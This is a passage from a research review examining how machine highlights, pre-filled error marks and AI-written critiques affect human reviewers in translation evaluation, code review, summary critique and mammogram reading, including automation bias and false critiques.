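Participants rated how helpful the highlights were on a scale from 1 to 9. From the least accurate highlights to the most accurate, the average ratings were 1.5, 3.25, 7 and 8. Participants also worked faster with the more accurate highlights. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that highlights start to help at an F1 score of about 80 percent, which falls between two of the accuracy levels they tested.

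The experiment can't show narrowing, or even whether poor highlights are worse than none, because everyone had highlights throughout. It also measured quality only by how closely each final translation matched a single reference version. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that highlights hinting at a particular reference will naturally lead to translations close to it, and that judging quality properly would require people to read the translations. Their article gives the same test statistic for every comparison of ratings, so it's hard to tell how strong the differences are.

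Their display coloured every word, with red for words that were probably wrong and green for those that were probably right. This could encourage narrowing more than the display in *QE4PE*, because green makes text look approved rather than merely unflagged. A translator might reasonably skip a green sentence and miss any errors in it. The researchers didn't compare the two kinds of display.

Whole-sentence labels have had limited benefits too. Shenoy and colleagues describe a study by Turchi and others in which coloured labels showed whether a machine-translated sentence was good enough to edit. The labels saved time only for sentences of 5 to 20 words that needed more than slight correction.

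In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) had 12 volunteers correct translations in six languages, using a spreadsheet, an editing program without highlights, or the same program with highlights from XCOMET or GPT-4o, which also explained its highlights in writing. Participants rated the mental demand at about 4.2 in the program without highlights, 2.9 with XCOMET and 2.7 with GPT-4o. Each person edited only two sentences per condition, and the researchers' direct test compared GPT-4o with the spreadsheet, so the program itself could account for much of the improvement. The main results cover workload, not how many errors participants missed. Lower demand could mean that the highlights made errors easier to find, or that participants spent less effort on unhighlighted text.

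## Evaluators who start from pre-filled error marks

People who grade machine translations mark errors without correcting them. An experiment with these evaluators is the best evidence that flags don't always make reviewers miss more errors in unflagged text.

The Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT, runs a yearly competition in which people judge the output of many translation systems. In the procedure described in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), an evaluator marks every faulty stretch of a translation and also gives it a score. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) compared this with a version that starts from machine-made marks:

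1. A program called GEMBA gives GPT-4 an English segment and its German translation and asks for a list of errors, each rated minor or major.
2. The evaluator sees the translation with those errors already highlighted.
3. The evaluator deletes wrong marks, changes their severity and adds marks for anything the machine missed.
4. The evaluator scores the translation from 0 to 100. The machine doesn't suggest a score.

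The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers. The study used 207 segments of about 18 words each, in 13 German versions, one of them by a human translator. GEMBA tends to mark too much, which suited the researchers because deleting a false flag takes less time than searching for a missed error.

| | Marks from scratch | Pre-filled marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
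| Share of marks rated major | 37% | 46% |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per mark | 71 | 31 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

Most of the extra marks came from the machine, which made 1.51 per segment before anyone edited them. The halved time per mark is therefore a flattering measure, since evaluators didn't have to make most of the marks themselves. They saved only 6 seconds per segment, or about 10 percent. (The 71 seconds also doesn't fit the other averages, because 58 seconds per segment at 0.45 marks comes to about 129 seconds per mark.)

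### Nonsense without a mark

The researchers added 12 attention checks for every 100 segments to test whether evaluators were still reading the unmarked text. Each check was a translation with a corrupted part that the machine's marks did not cover. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The machine had correctly marked "He", which should have been "they", but the corrupted words had no mark. Evaluators also saw the uncorrupted version at another point.

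| | Marks from scratch | Pre-filled marks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator marked the corrupted passage | 56% | 71% |
| Corrupted version got more marks than the original | 54% | 61% |
| Corrupted version got a lower score than the original | 86% | 76% |

The first row shows the opposite of narrowing, since evaluators with pre-filled marks were 15 points more likely to mark an error that the machine had left unmarked. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because one pass through all the translations included about 320 checks if the stated rate held throughout. But only a few people did the checks, and one group may have contained more diligent markers.

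The last row is evidence against this. Without pre-filled marks, evaluators gave the corrupted version a lower score in 86 percent of cases but marked the corruption in only 56 percent. So in at least 30 percent of cases, they lowered the score without marking the corruption. Some of them had probably noticed it and not bothered to mark it. Evaluators who were already editing marks may have been more willing to add another. If so, the 15-point gap partly reflects willingness to mark rather than better detection.

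The scores are also an imperfect measure of detection. An evaluator who misses the nonsense may still score that version lower by chance, which is more likely when scores are erratic, as they were without pre-filled marks. When both versions carry the same machine marks, an inattentive evaluator might give them the same score and fail the check. The checks are therefore good evidence against a large, general loss of attention, but they don't establish that pre-filled marks made evaluators notice more.

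Oddly, corrupting one passage added about one mark on average without pre-filling (from 0.85 to 1.86) but more than two with it (from 2.19 to 4.48). Evaluators may have marked each word of the nonsense separately. Alternatively, the machine may have placed extra marks near the corruption, which could have led evaluators to it.

The bigger limitation is that the corruptions were glaring. Someone skimming a sentence about a meeting will probably stop at "squirrels". A reversed meaning or a wrong number can read naturally, and in *QE4PE* many translators missed errors like these even when they were highlighted. Evaluators who skim unmarked text could catch gibberish and still miss far more subtle errors than they would have without flags.

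### Trust before and after a check

Evaluators accepted 84 percent of the machine's marks in the document just before an attention check and 73 percent in the document just after. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this drop as a slight loss of trust and a sign that evaluators were sensitive to the machine's mistakes. That is plausible, since an evaluator who has just seen the machine leave nonsense unmarked has good reason to doubt it.

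The drop concerns how evaluators treated marked text, though, so it doesn't show whether they also searched the unmarked text more carefully, which would protect them from omission errors. It also averages over checks that evaluators caught and checks that they missed. If noticing the machine's failure caused the drop, it should appear mainly after the checks they caught.

The checks may have caused some of the alertness they were meant to measure. An evaluator who sees a dozen obvious errors left unmarked in every hundred segments quickly learns that unmarked text can contain errors. In ordinary use, a GPT-4 system would seldom leave such errors unmarked, so evaluators would get fewer reminders. Evaluators deleted, kept and added marks at steady rates throughout the task, and Zouhar and colleagues conclude that no automation bias built up over time. But because the checks appeared regularly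 throughout, we would expect steady rates even if evaluators become complacent without checks.

### Segments with no machine marks

The attention checks used artificial errors, but the evaluators' ordinary edits show what they did with real translations. The last row of the next table combines segments with four or more machine marks.

| Machine marks in the segment | Share of segments | Evaluator deleted at least one | Evaluator added at least one |
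|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | none to delete | 12% |
| 1 | 38% | 28% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 31% | 29% |
| 3 | 10% | 38% | 32% |
| 4 or more | 9% | 31% | 35% |

Evaluators rarely added a mark where the machine had made none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the machine missed little, but evaluators would also add few marks if the machine's marks led them to assume that unmarked segments were fine and not look for errors there.

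Evaluators added more marks where the machine had already made several. Translations with many machine marks are probably worse, and an evaluator who wants to move a mark has to delete it and draw another, which counts as an addition. This could explain the extra marks more simply than the idea that flags make people more critical of the surrounding text, as they may have done for the Italian translators in *QE4PE*.

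Zouhar and colleagues don't report how often evaluators who marked the same translations from scratch found an error in the segments that the machine left blank. A rate of about 12 percent would mean that pre-filling caused no loss in those segments, while 25 percent would mean that it roughly halved detections. The paper states only that evaluation from scratch is comparable, without saying in what respect. The data have been released, so someone else could make the count.

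They also propose skipping the blank segments, which would save up to 24 percent of the budget. When they replaced the scores for these segments with a perfect 100, only one pair of translation systems changed places in the ranking. That may be acceptable for a competition, where the purpose is to rank systems. But if the purpose is to find errors, evaluators would see only the segments with pre-filled marks, and nobody would read the 12 percent of blank segments in which evaluators did find something.

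### Better judgement or shared anchoring?

Pre-filled marks made evaluators more consistent. Agreement between different evaluators rose from 0.38 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rank the translations in the same order. Agreement between an evaluator's first scores and their own scores two months later rose from 0.22 to 0.49.

Scores were more stable when evaluators started from the machine's marks. The marks may have improved everyone's judgement, and may also have pulled their scores towards the same starting point. Zouhar and colleagues reject automation bias as the reason for the stability because only people assigned the scores. But those people had the machine's marks in front of them, and their average score was 5 points lower than without the marks. The machine's own ratings were also very consistent, which the researchers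 attribute to it being in effect a single evaluator, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

One result suggests that pre-filled marks improved the evaluators' scores. Scores given with the marks correlated at 0.29 with ratings that WMT had separately collected from experts who marked errors in more detail, compared with 0.24 for scores given from scratch. The gain is small, but anchoring to the machine's marks would not raise agreement with outside experts unless the marks were informative. However, the machine was built on GPT-4, and both it and the evaluators who used its marks ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. That system may have been the best, or the evaluators may have picked up the machine's bias toward GPT-4 output.

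A better experiment would start from an independent list of errors, both obvious and subtle. The researchers would hide a random half of the machine's correct marks, so that chance decided which errors went unflagged. Evaluators who saw no marks would provide the baseline. Some groups would get no attention checks, to show whether the checks keep people alert.

The same experiment could test for anchoring by showing some pairs of evaluators the same half of the marks and other pairs different halves. If the marks anchor evaluators, agreement should rise mainly in pairs who saw the same half. If the marks improve their judgement, each evaluator should also come closer to the independent list, whichever half they saw.

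### Google's experiment with professional raters

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) carried out part of such a test at Google. The participants were professional translators who regularly evaluate translations. They first marked errors in English–German and Chinese–English news texts from the 2023 competition. They then edited existing marks without being told whether these were their own, a colleague's or from one of two machines, one of which was GEMBA.

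Here, people working from scratch made 2.7 times as many marks as the machines, whereas in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment GEMBA made more than three times as many as people. The texts and procedures differed, but the contrast casts doubt on the idea that the machine had left little to find. It also suggests that Zouhar and colleagues' from-scratch evaluators set a low baseline, which would leave few errors that flags could make people miss.

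For every 100 machine marks, evaluators of Chinese–English translations deleted 29 and added 174, ending with 245. Evaluators of English–German translations deleted 25 and added 202, ending with 277. When they started from scratch, they made about 270 marks for each language pair. The totals hardly changed, but as in the code-review experiment with GPT-4, evaluators could still have missed more of the unflagged errors. The next table roughly estimates this loss under two guesses about how many of the flagged errors people would have found without help. The estimates treat the marks that evaluators kept or changed as real errors and combine averages calculated in different ways.

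| Flagged errors found without help | Other marks from scratch | Marks added to the machine's | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all | 199 | 174 | −13% |
| Chinese–English, half | 235 | 174 | −26% |
| English–German, all | 195 | 202 | +4% |
| English–German, half | 233 | 202 | −13% |

These figures are consistent with no narrowing in German, but also with moderate narrowing in both language pairs. They may also understate the narrowing, because each evaluator who edited machine marks had earlier marked the same translations from scratch and may have remembered some of the errors. A second reading also helps by itself, since evaluators who went back to their own marks added another 30 to 41 percent.

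This also complicates Riley and colleagues' evidence on anchoring. They compared evaluators' marks with a standard that other evaluators had produced by editing human marks. Starting from machine marks brought evaluators closer to this standard in most comparisons. In English–German, for example, the overlap (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.37 to 0.43 in one comparison and from 0.38 to 0.40 in another. Shared anchoring is a less likely explanation for the gain because the standard did not start from machine marks. It is still possible, because the people who set the standard also edited machine marks on the same translations, and those marks may have influenced them if they edited them first. The second reading could also explain the gain.

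Riley and colleagues also planted false flags by marking major errors at random places where none of three evaluators had found any. Evaluators left 13 percent of these flags unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 percent in English–German. Most evaluators deleted nearly all of them, but one kept 79 percent. Automation bias may therefore be serious in a few reviewers even when the average looks acceptable.

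### Later competitions

WMT evaluators still marked errors themselves in 2025, rather than starting from pre-filled marks (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). The organisers also dropped their quality-control checks because they were costly and had low reliability, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on attention checks.

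One likely obstacle to pre-filling is that WMT also uses human marks to test automatic evaluation tools. If people start from one tool's marks, that tool will appear more accurate than it is, and Zouhar and colleagues themselves advise against pre-filling for this purpose. The evaluation software presented in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) still offers the option.

WMT (2026) plans to use Pearmut in its 2026 competition to show evaluators several translations of the same text side by side, with results due at the conference in November. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on English–Japanese translations, without pre-filled marks. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two evaluators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. Evaluators also marked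 fewer errors per segment (1.5 instead of 1.9), so part of the time saved may have come from less thorough marking.

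## Critiques that contain false claims

Unlike a highlight, which can only mark the wrong place, a critique can also argue convincingly for an error that isn't there. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review research papers, the systems received only the text of each paper but in rare cases criticised details of its figures. These comments read like ordinary peer review, so an author or editor who doesn't know that the system had only the text could easily take them seriously.

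Much of the research on how people use critiques comes from companies that build language models. These companies pay people to judge a model's answers and use the judgements to train it, so training can reward errors that the judges miss.

### Critiques of summaries

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries and tested whether this helped people find flaws. Each person read a summary of one aspect of a longer text and wrote as many criticisms of it as they could. Some had no help, while others also saw up to eight machine-written critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. They could copy a critique into their answer with one click and edit it. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberately hidden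 flaw.

With the machine's help, people wrote about 50 percent more critiques. They took most of these from the machine and edited only 15 percent of those. Most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws, typically something the summary had left out, but people also reported more serious ones. When the model had written the summary, people criticised 78 percent of summaries with help and 54 percent without, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6.

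More criticism isn't necessarily better, since people might have accepted false critiques. Saunders and colleagues checked this with the deliberately flawed summaries, whose writers knew where the flaw was. People found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The summary writers also assessed each critique and judged about the same share valid in both conditions, 71 percent with help and 73 percent without.

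People wrote more invalid critiques with help because they wrote more critiques overall and a similar share were invalid. They wrote 0.96 valid critiques per summary with help and 0.62 without. The shares above imply roughly 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without. Help therefore added about one invalid critique for every two valid ones.

The experiment doesn't show whether people missed more of the flaws the machine hadn't mentioned. People who had the machine's help took about as many critiques from it as unaided people wrote in total, and wrote only about half as many of their own. As with the code reviews that started from GPT-4's comments, part of that drop is automatic. Saunders and colleagues published the hidden flaws and the critiques that people saw, so someone could compare how often people with and without the machine's help found a hidden flaw that it had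 missed.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the same idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT's critiques quote parts of a program and comment on each.

To train it, the researchers needed programs with known bugs, so they had contractors plant them:

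1. A contractor edited a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The contractor ran a machine critic on the program to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs harder to find.
3. The same contractor ranked three machine-written critiques of the program alongside their own description of the bug. Knowing the bug made it much easier to tell a good critique from one that only sounded good.
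4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these rankings. The researchers then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

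The researchers also gave some contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. These contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written each one. The programs in this comparison had bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had caught.

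People who started from CriticGPT's comments left fewer clear and serious problems out of their critiques than people without help, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained hallucinated bugs and nitpicks more often than those of unaided people, but less often than CriticGPT's own. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to unaided ones 60.4 percent of the time, and CriticGPT's critiques to unaided ones 62.8 percent of the time. So the people contributed mostly by removing false or trivial comments, and raters' overall preferences don't show that this made the critiques better.

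McAleese and colleagues did not measure how often people found bugs that CriticGPT missed. Contractors may have added few comments because CriticGPT's critique narrowed their attention, or because it left little to add. A direct test would compare how often contractors caught the bugs CriticGPT missed with and without its comments. Programs whose bugs an earlier rater had caught would suit this test, because people can find those bugs without help.

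### Answers that had passed as flawless

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24 percent of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

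The critique probably caused only part of this difference. Contractors saw critiques only for answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those answers were probably worse than average. Suppose 6 percent of the answers were bad, and CriticGPT reported problems in half of all the answers, including every bad one. A second contractor with no critique would then downgrade 12 percent of the answers with reported problems.

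The researchers also don't report whether the downgrades were correct, so some may have been commission errors. In the other 76 percent of cases, contractors did not find a serious problem, so most of the critiques they read were false, trivial or unconvincing.

On harder problems, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve contractors' choices. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct. They saw a critique of each solution but couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues had to generate many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool a person, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in those solutions either.

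### Believing a false critique

A hallucinated critique can do harm if the reader believes it, spends time refuting it, or takes later critiques, including true ones, less seriously because of it.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that its contractors sometimes made mistakes after seeing hallucinated critiques, but doesn't report how often. The ratings of assisted critiques also suggest that contractors left some of CriticGPT's false or trivial claims in their final reviews, which is evidence that they believed them. The developers who kept 89 percent of GPT-4's comments may also have kept some that were false or trivial.

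To measure properly how much reviewers believe critiques, researchers need to plant false ones. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes planting one type of error at a time in critiques of video captions, but a model used those critiques, not a person.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came closer with an experiment on teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw a language model's score for each quality, with its reasons, and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed 26 of the model's scores by at least two points, making 17 too harsh and nine too generous.

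The teachers clearly disagreed with 40 percent of the falsely harsh scores and agreed with or stayed neutral on the rest. They clearly disagreed with 51 percent of the falsely generous scores, and also disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ones. Larger errors were easier to notice. The teachers rejected 29 percent of planted scores that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

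Teachers usually kept their own score when they let a false one pass. They revised 21 percent of their scores where the model's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct. It is less clear how many revisions moved towards the error. Dong and colleagues report that 17 percent of the revised scores did, which would be only about 11 of 312 scores. But they compare this with a percentage of all scores, revised or not. If the 17 percent was also calculated from all scores, about 53 moved towards the error, which would be most of the revisions on planted items.

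These teachers were partly protected because they had recorded their own scores before they saw the model's and had been told in the instructions that the model could be wrong. Contractors who start from a pre-filled review have no judgement of their own to compare it with, so they may believe false critiques more often. The study also had no control group that scored the videos twice without the model, so the teachers may have made some of their revisions even without seeing its scores.

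A written argument seems to make a false verdict more harmful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Separate groups saw different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, and its verdict was right for about 60 percent of them.

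Without help, people correctly judged 71.3 percent of the sentences that the assistant got right and 61.5 percent of those it got wrong. When they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning, they correctly judged 84 to 86 percent of the sentences it got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on those it got wrong. Seeing the verdict alone did not significantly reduce their accuracy, though the drop may have been too small to detect. With search results and quoted evidence but no reasoning or verdict, people correctly judged 64.0 percent of the sentences that the assistant got wrong, so the evidence itself did not make them less accurate.

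Jain and colleagues don't separate true sentences that the assistant called false from false sentences that it called true. Only the first kind of mistake is a false critique, so the experiment shows that people believe wrong arguments, but not how often they believe false critiques.

If several people read the same false critique, they may all make the same mistake. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have pulled the ratings together, but with only four people and one paper, the closer agreement could easily be chance.

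### Time spent on refutation

A false critique can take a long time to check, even when it is short. McAleese and colleagues print CriticGPT's review of a short encryption program and note that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug, without saying which. One comment says the program uses the wrong name for a software library, and another says it discards a tag meant to show whether the message has been altered. To check these comments, a reader has to know how the library is packaged and what the tag does.

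If a critique takes too long to check, people may not check it, and may end up believing a false claim instead of wasting time on disproving it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which asked 45 scientists to assess AI-written reviews of research papers, one scientist said a criticism of a paper's code seemed correct but admitted not having read all of the code.

The experiments give little evidence on how much time false critiques waste. Saunders and colleagues warned that too many false critiques would waste people's time, but in their experiment people took only slightly longer when they had up to eight critiques to read. They may have saved time by copying critiques instead of writing them, or by searching less for other flaws. In the code-review experiment where every supplied comment was correct, developers who received the comments still spent more time reading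 and writing comments than those who worked alone. None of these studies measured the time spent on false critiques separately from true ones. Researchers could do this by adding a single false comment to the reviews that some participants receive.

Judging a critique can also be quicker than doing the original task. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that people took 22.4 minutes to answer English exam questions and 15.5 minutes to judge a model's critiques of answers. But these times are for whole tasks, including good and bad critiques.

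Newer code reviewers make their claims easier to test. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family reviewed bug fixes, some of which looked right but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a fix, 216 included a test that a developer can repeat in moments, either a specific input and the output it produced or a command the model had run and its result.

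Repeating the test doesn't always show whether a critique is right, though, because it refutes claims about what the code does more easily than claims about what it should do. Most of the false alarms were about behaviour that the official fix also had. A developer who tried the example would see what the critique described, but would still have to decide whether the program was supposed to do that.

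Another option is to have a machine remove false comments before anyone reads them. *HalluJudge* (2026) tested this on projects at the software company Atlassian. It detected comments that didn't fit the code with an F1 score of 0.85, at an average cost of less than one cent. About 67 percent of its assessments matched what developers thought of the comments. A filter like this would save some checking but would also let some false comments through and remove some true ones.

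### Ignoring the next critique

False critiques may make people ignore true ones, just as frequent false alarms make people less likely to comply with later alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. The evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving studies in which false alarms made people respond to fewer warnings, and others in which they made little difference.

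A false critique could have a weaker or stronger effect on reviewers than a false alarm, because a critique gives reasons and takes longer to dismiss. The effect could be weaker because a reader can judge each critique on its argument, even if the last one was wrong. But someone who has just spent ten minutes refuting a false claim may be less willing to examine another.

Whether people lose trust also depends on whether they find out the machine was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation. They followed the chatbot 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong and 67 percent of the time if it had always been right. Among people who never learned the correct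 answers, the rates were 48 and 38 percent.

The results also suggest that people who lose trust in a machine discount its true claims along with its false ones. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. However, the experiment involved advice on general questions, not criticism of someone's work. A programmer who can run the code will sometimes discover that a critique was false, but a person judging an essay may never find out and may keep trusting a bad critic.

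None of these studies tests whether a false critique changes how readers respond to a later true one. In the translation experiment, evaluators accepted fewer of the machine's marks just after it had missed an obvious error, but a missed error is not a false claim. People also ignore critiques for other reasons. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), many peer reviewers disregarded an AI's comments as shallow and generic. A long list of true but trivial complaints could therefore have much the same effect as false ones.

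Some loss of trust may be useful. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a study in which drivers with an unreliable warning system coped better when it missed a hazard, because they had learned to ignore it. The translators who noticed that their highlights were often wrong kept checking every sentence, perhaps for the same reason. False critiques might reduce narrowing, but only by making people use the true critiques less.

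### Catching more bugs and inventing more

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to identify a real bug, but also to make a false claim. Researchers describe this trade-off using *precision*, the share of the machine's claims that are true, and *recall*, another name for coverage.

McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control the balance. It makes CriticGPT start a critique by quoting a piece of the program, and generates four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes CriticGPT quote and comment on another piece, and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques of different lengths. The procedure then picks the one with the highest total on this rule:

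total = reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Here, a highlight is a quoted piece of the program with a comment attached. The length modifier is a number the researchers choose, and a higher value favours longer critiques.

Suppose a program has five real bugs, and the search has produced three critiques. The numbers are invented.

| | Short critique | Medium critique | Long critique |
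|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Real bugs reported | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| False claims | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% | 67% |
| Recall | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Reward score | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total with modifier 0 | **1.5** | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total with modifier 0.3 | 2.1 | **2.2** | 1.9 |
| Total with modifier 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | **3.1** |

With a modifier of 0, the rule picks the short critique, which is correct but misses three bugs. With 0.5, it picks the long one, which misses one bug but contains two false claims. The modifier is in effect the drop in reward score that the researchers will accept to get one more comment. They can change it without retraining the model.

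In their experiments, McAleese and colleagues used four settings that gave critiques with an average of two to five highlights, and mostly reported results for the setting that averaged four. They say they don't know which balance helps people most. The best balance depends on what people do with the critique. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often, so a long critique might suit them if they are good at recognising false claims. A shorter one would be safer if they tend to believe what they read or have little time to check it.

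Other ways of making a critic more thorough can also produce false claims. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often rejected correct code, and that more detailed instructions could lead them to report errors that didn't exist. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined the reviews of different models, which can only add claims. The combined reviews contained false claims, and although the models were fairly recent, they still reported only 56.7 percent of the planted errors, as counted by an automatic matching program. People would have had to find the rest themselves.

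### Tuning a reviewer for precision

For the code reviewer that it released to developers, OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to get higher precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, however many real bugs it can find. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

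value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost saved if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth showing:

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 15 minutes. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 27 percent chance of being correct (20/75). If the bug would take only 10 minutes to fix later, the chance has to be above 80 percent (20/25). A reviewer should therefore be willing to raise serious bugs at lower confidence than minor ones.

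The best balance between missed errors and false alarms is different when no person reads the critique. Trębacz and colleagues say that automated checks used to train a code-writing model can be oversensitive, because catching as many errors as possible matters more there than avoiding false alarms. They therefore treat reviewing code for developers as a separate task. When their reviewer could read the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines.

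Developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the released reviewer's comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers left 60 to 70 percent of machine-written comments unresolved, though the tools and projects differed. Neither figure measures precision, because a developer may ignore a true comment about a trivial problem or change sound code in response to a false one. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80 percent of reactions to comments were positive, but this leaves out developers who didn't react.

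The formula covers the time spent checking and the damage from believing a false claim, but it values each comment separately. False alarms gradually erode trust, so the damage from each one depends on how many came before. The formula also leaves out what happens when the tool makes no comment. A more precise tool leaves more real bugs unflagged, and developers may trust its silence because its comments are accurate. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. They report fewer merged changes that needed a later bug fix, which is encouraging, but they give no figures and don't compare how many unflagged bugs developers catch with and without the tool.

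## How flags should be presented

A tool can show its flags from the start, show them only when the reviewer asks, or hold them back until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Kunar compared these arrangements in two experiments on mammograms. Each experiment had 20 volunteers, who searched 1,000 images under each of two arrangements. A hundred of the images contained a cancer, and of these, 60 had a correct box, 20 had a misplaced box and 20 had no box, as in Kunar and colleagues' earlier experiments.

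### Flags at once, on request or afterwards

In the first experiment, volunteers either saw the boxes immediately or gave an answer first and then chose whether to check it against the software. In the second, volunteers in the review-first condition always saw the software's result after their first answer, and then confirmed or changed it.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, marks from the start | 26% | 30% |
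| Experiment 1, marks on request | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2, marks from the start | 29% | no significant difference |
| Experiment 2, review-first | 21% | no significant difference |

Volunteers who could ask for marks did so on only 34 percent of images, and not significantly more often when the image contained a cancer. They missed more cancers than with automatic marks, mainly because they did not ask for marks that would have been correct. They also raised fewer false alarms, probably because they saw fewer wrong marks. When they asked for a mark, they missed cancers about as often as with automatic marks, but a wrong mark on a cancer-free image misled them more often.

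People may have seldom asked for marks partly because they made little effort. Kunar had to discard 14 percent of the responses in the first experiment, many of them made in under a fifth of a second, and told people in the second to take their time. That also makes it harder to compare the 32 percent in one experiment with the 21 percent in the other. Hupse and colleagues, whom Kunar cites, found marks more effective on request than when shown automatically, but their readers saw many more cancers than they would in a clinic, and saw some images more than once. Those readers also seldom asked for marks.

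Volunteers did better overall with the review-first display, but the advantage came almost entirely from images with a misplaced mark. Results did not differ significantly between the two displays when the cancer was unmarked. When the mark was correct, volunteers missed more cancers with the review-first display (11 percent) than with the other display (6 percent). Kunar suggests that people who have already given an answer tend to stick to it, even when the software is right.

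The net benefit of a review-first display therefore depends on the share of cancers the software marks correctly. If the overall miss rates give equal weight to correct, misplaced and missing marks, as Kunar's statistical test does, volunteers missed about 40 percent of cancers without a correct mark when marks appeared from the start, and 26 percent in the review-first condition. Since 60 of the 100 cancers had correct marks, total misses would have fallen only from about 20 to 17 percent. On these figures, volunteers would miss more cancers in total with a review-first display than with marks shown from the start once the software correctly marked more than about 74 percent of cancers.

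It isn't certain why review-first helped when the mark was misplaced. Volunteers spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and only half a second on the second, so they did not search again. Kunar thinks they took the mark as a sign that they had missed something and changed their answer to yes. A yes counted as a success even if the volunteer had the wrong spot in mind. An editor who did the same would change a sound sentence and leave the real error in place. But if marks simply prompted people to say yes, false alarms on marked, cancer-free images should also have risen, and they did not rise significantly. Perhaps volunteers found these cancers on the first look, before the mark could draw their eyes away. Comparing their first and second answers would show which explanation is right.

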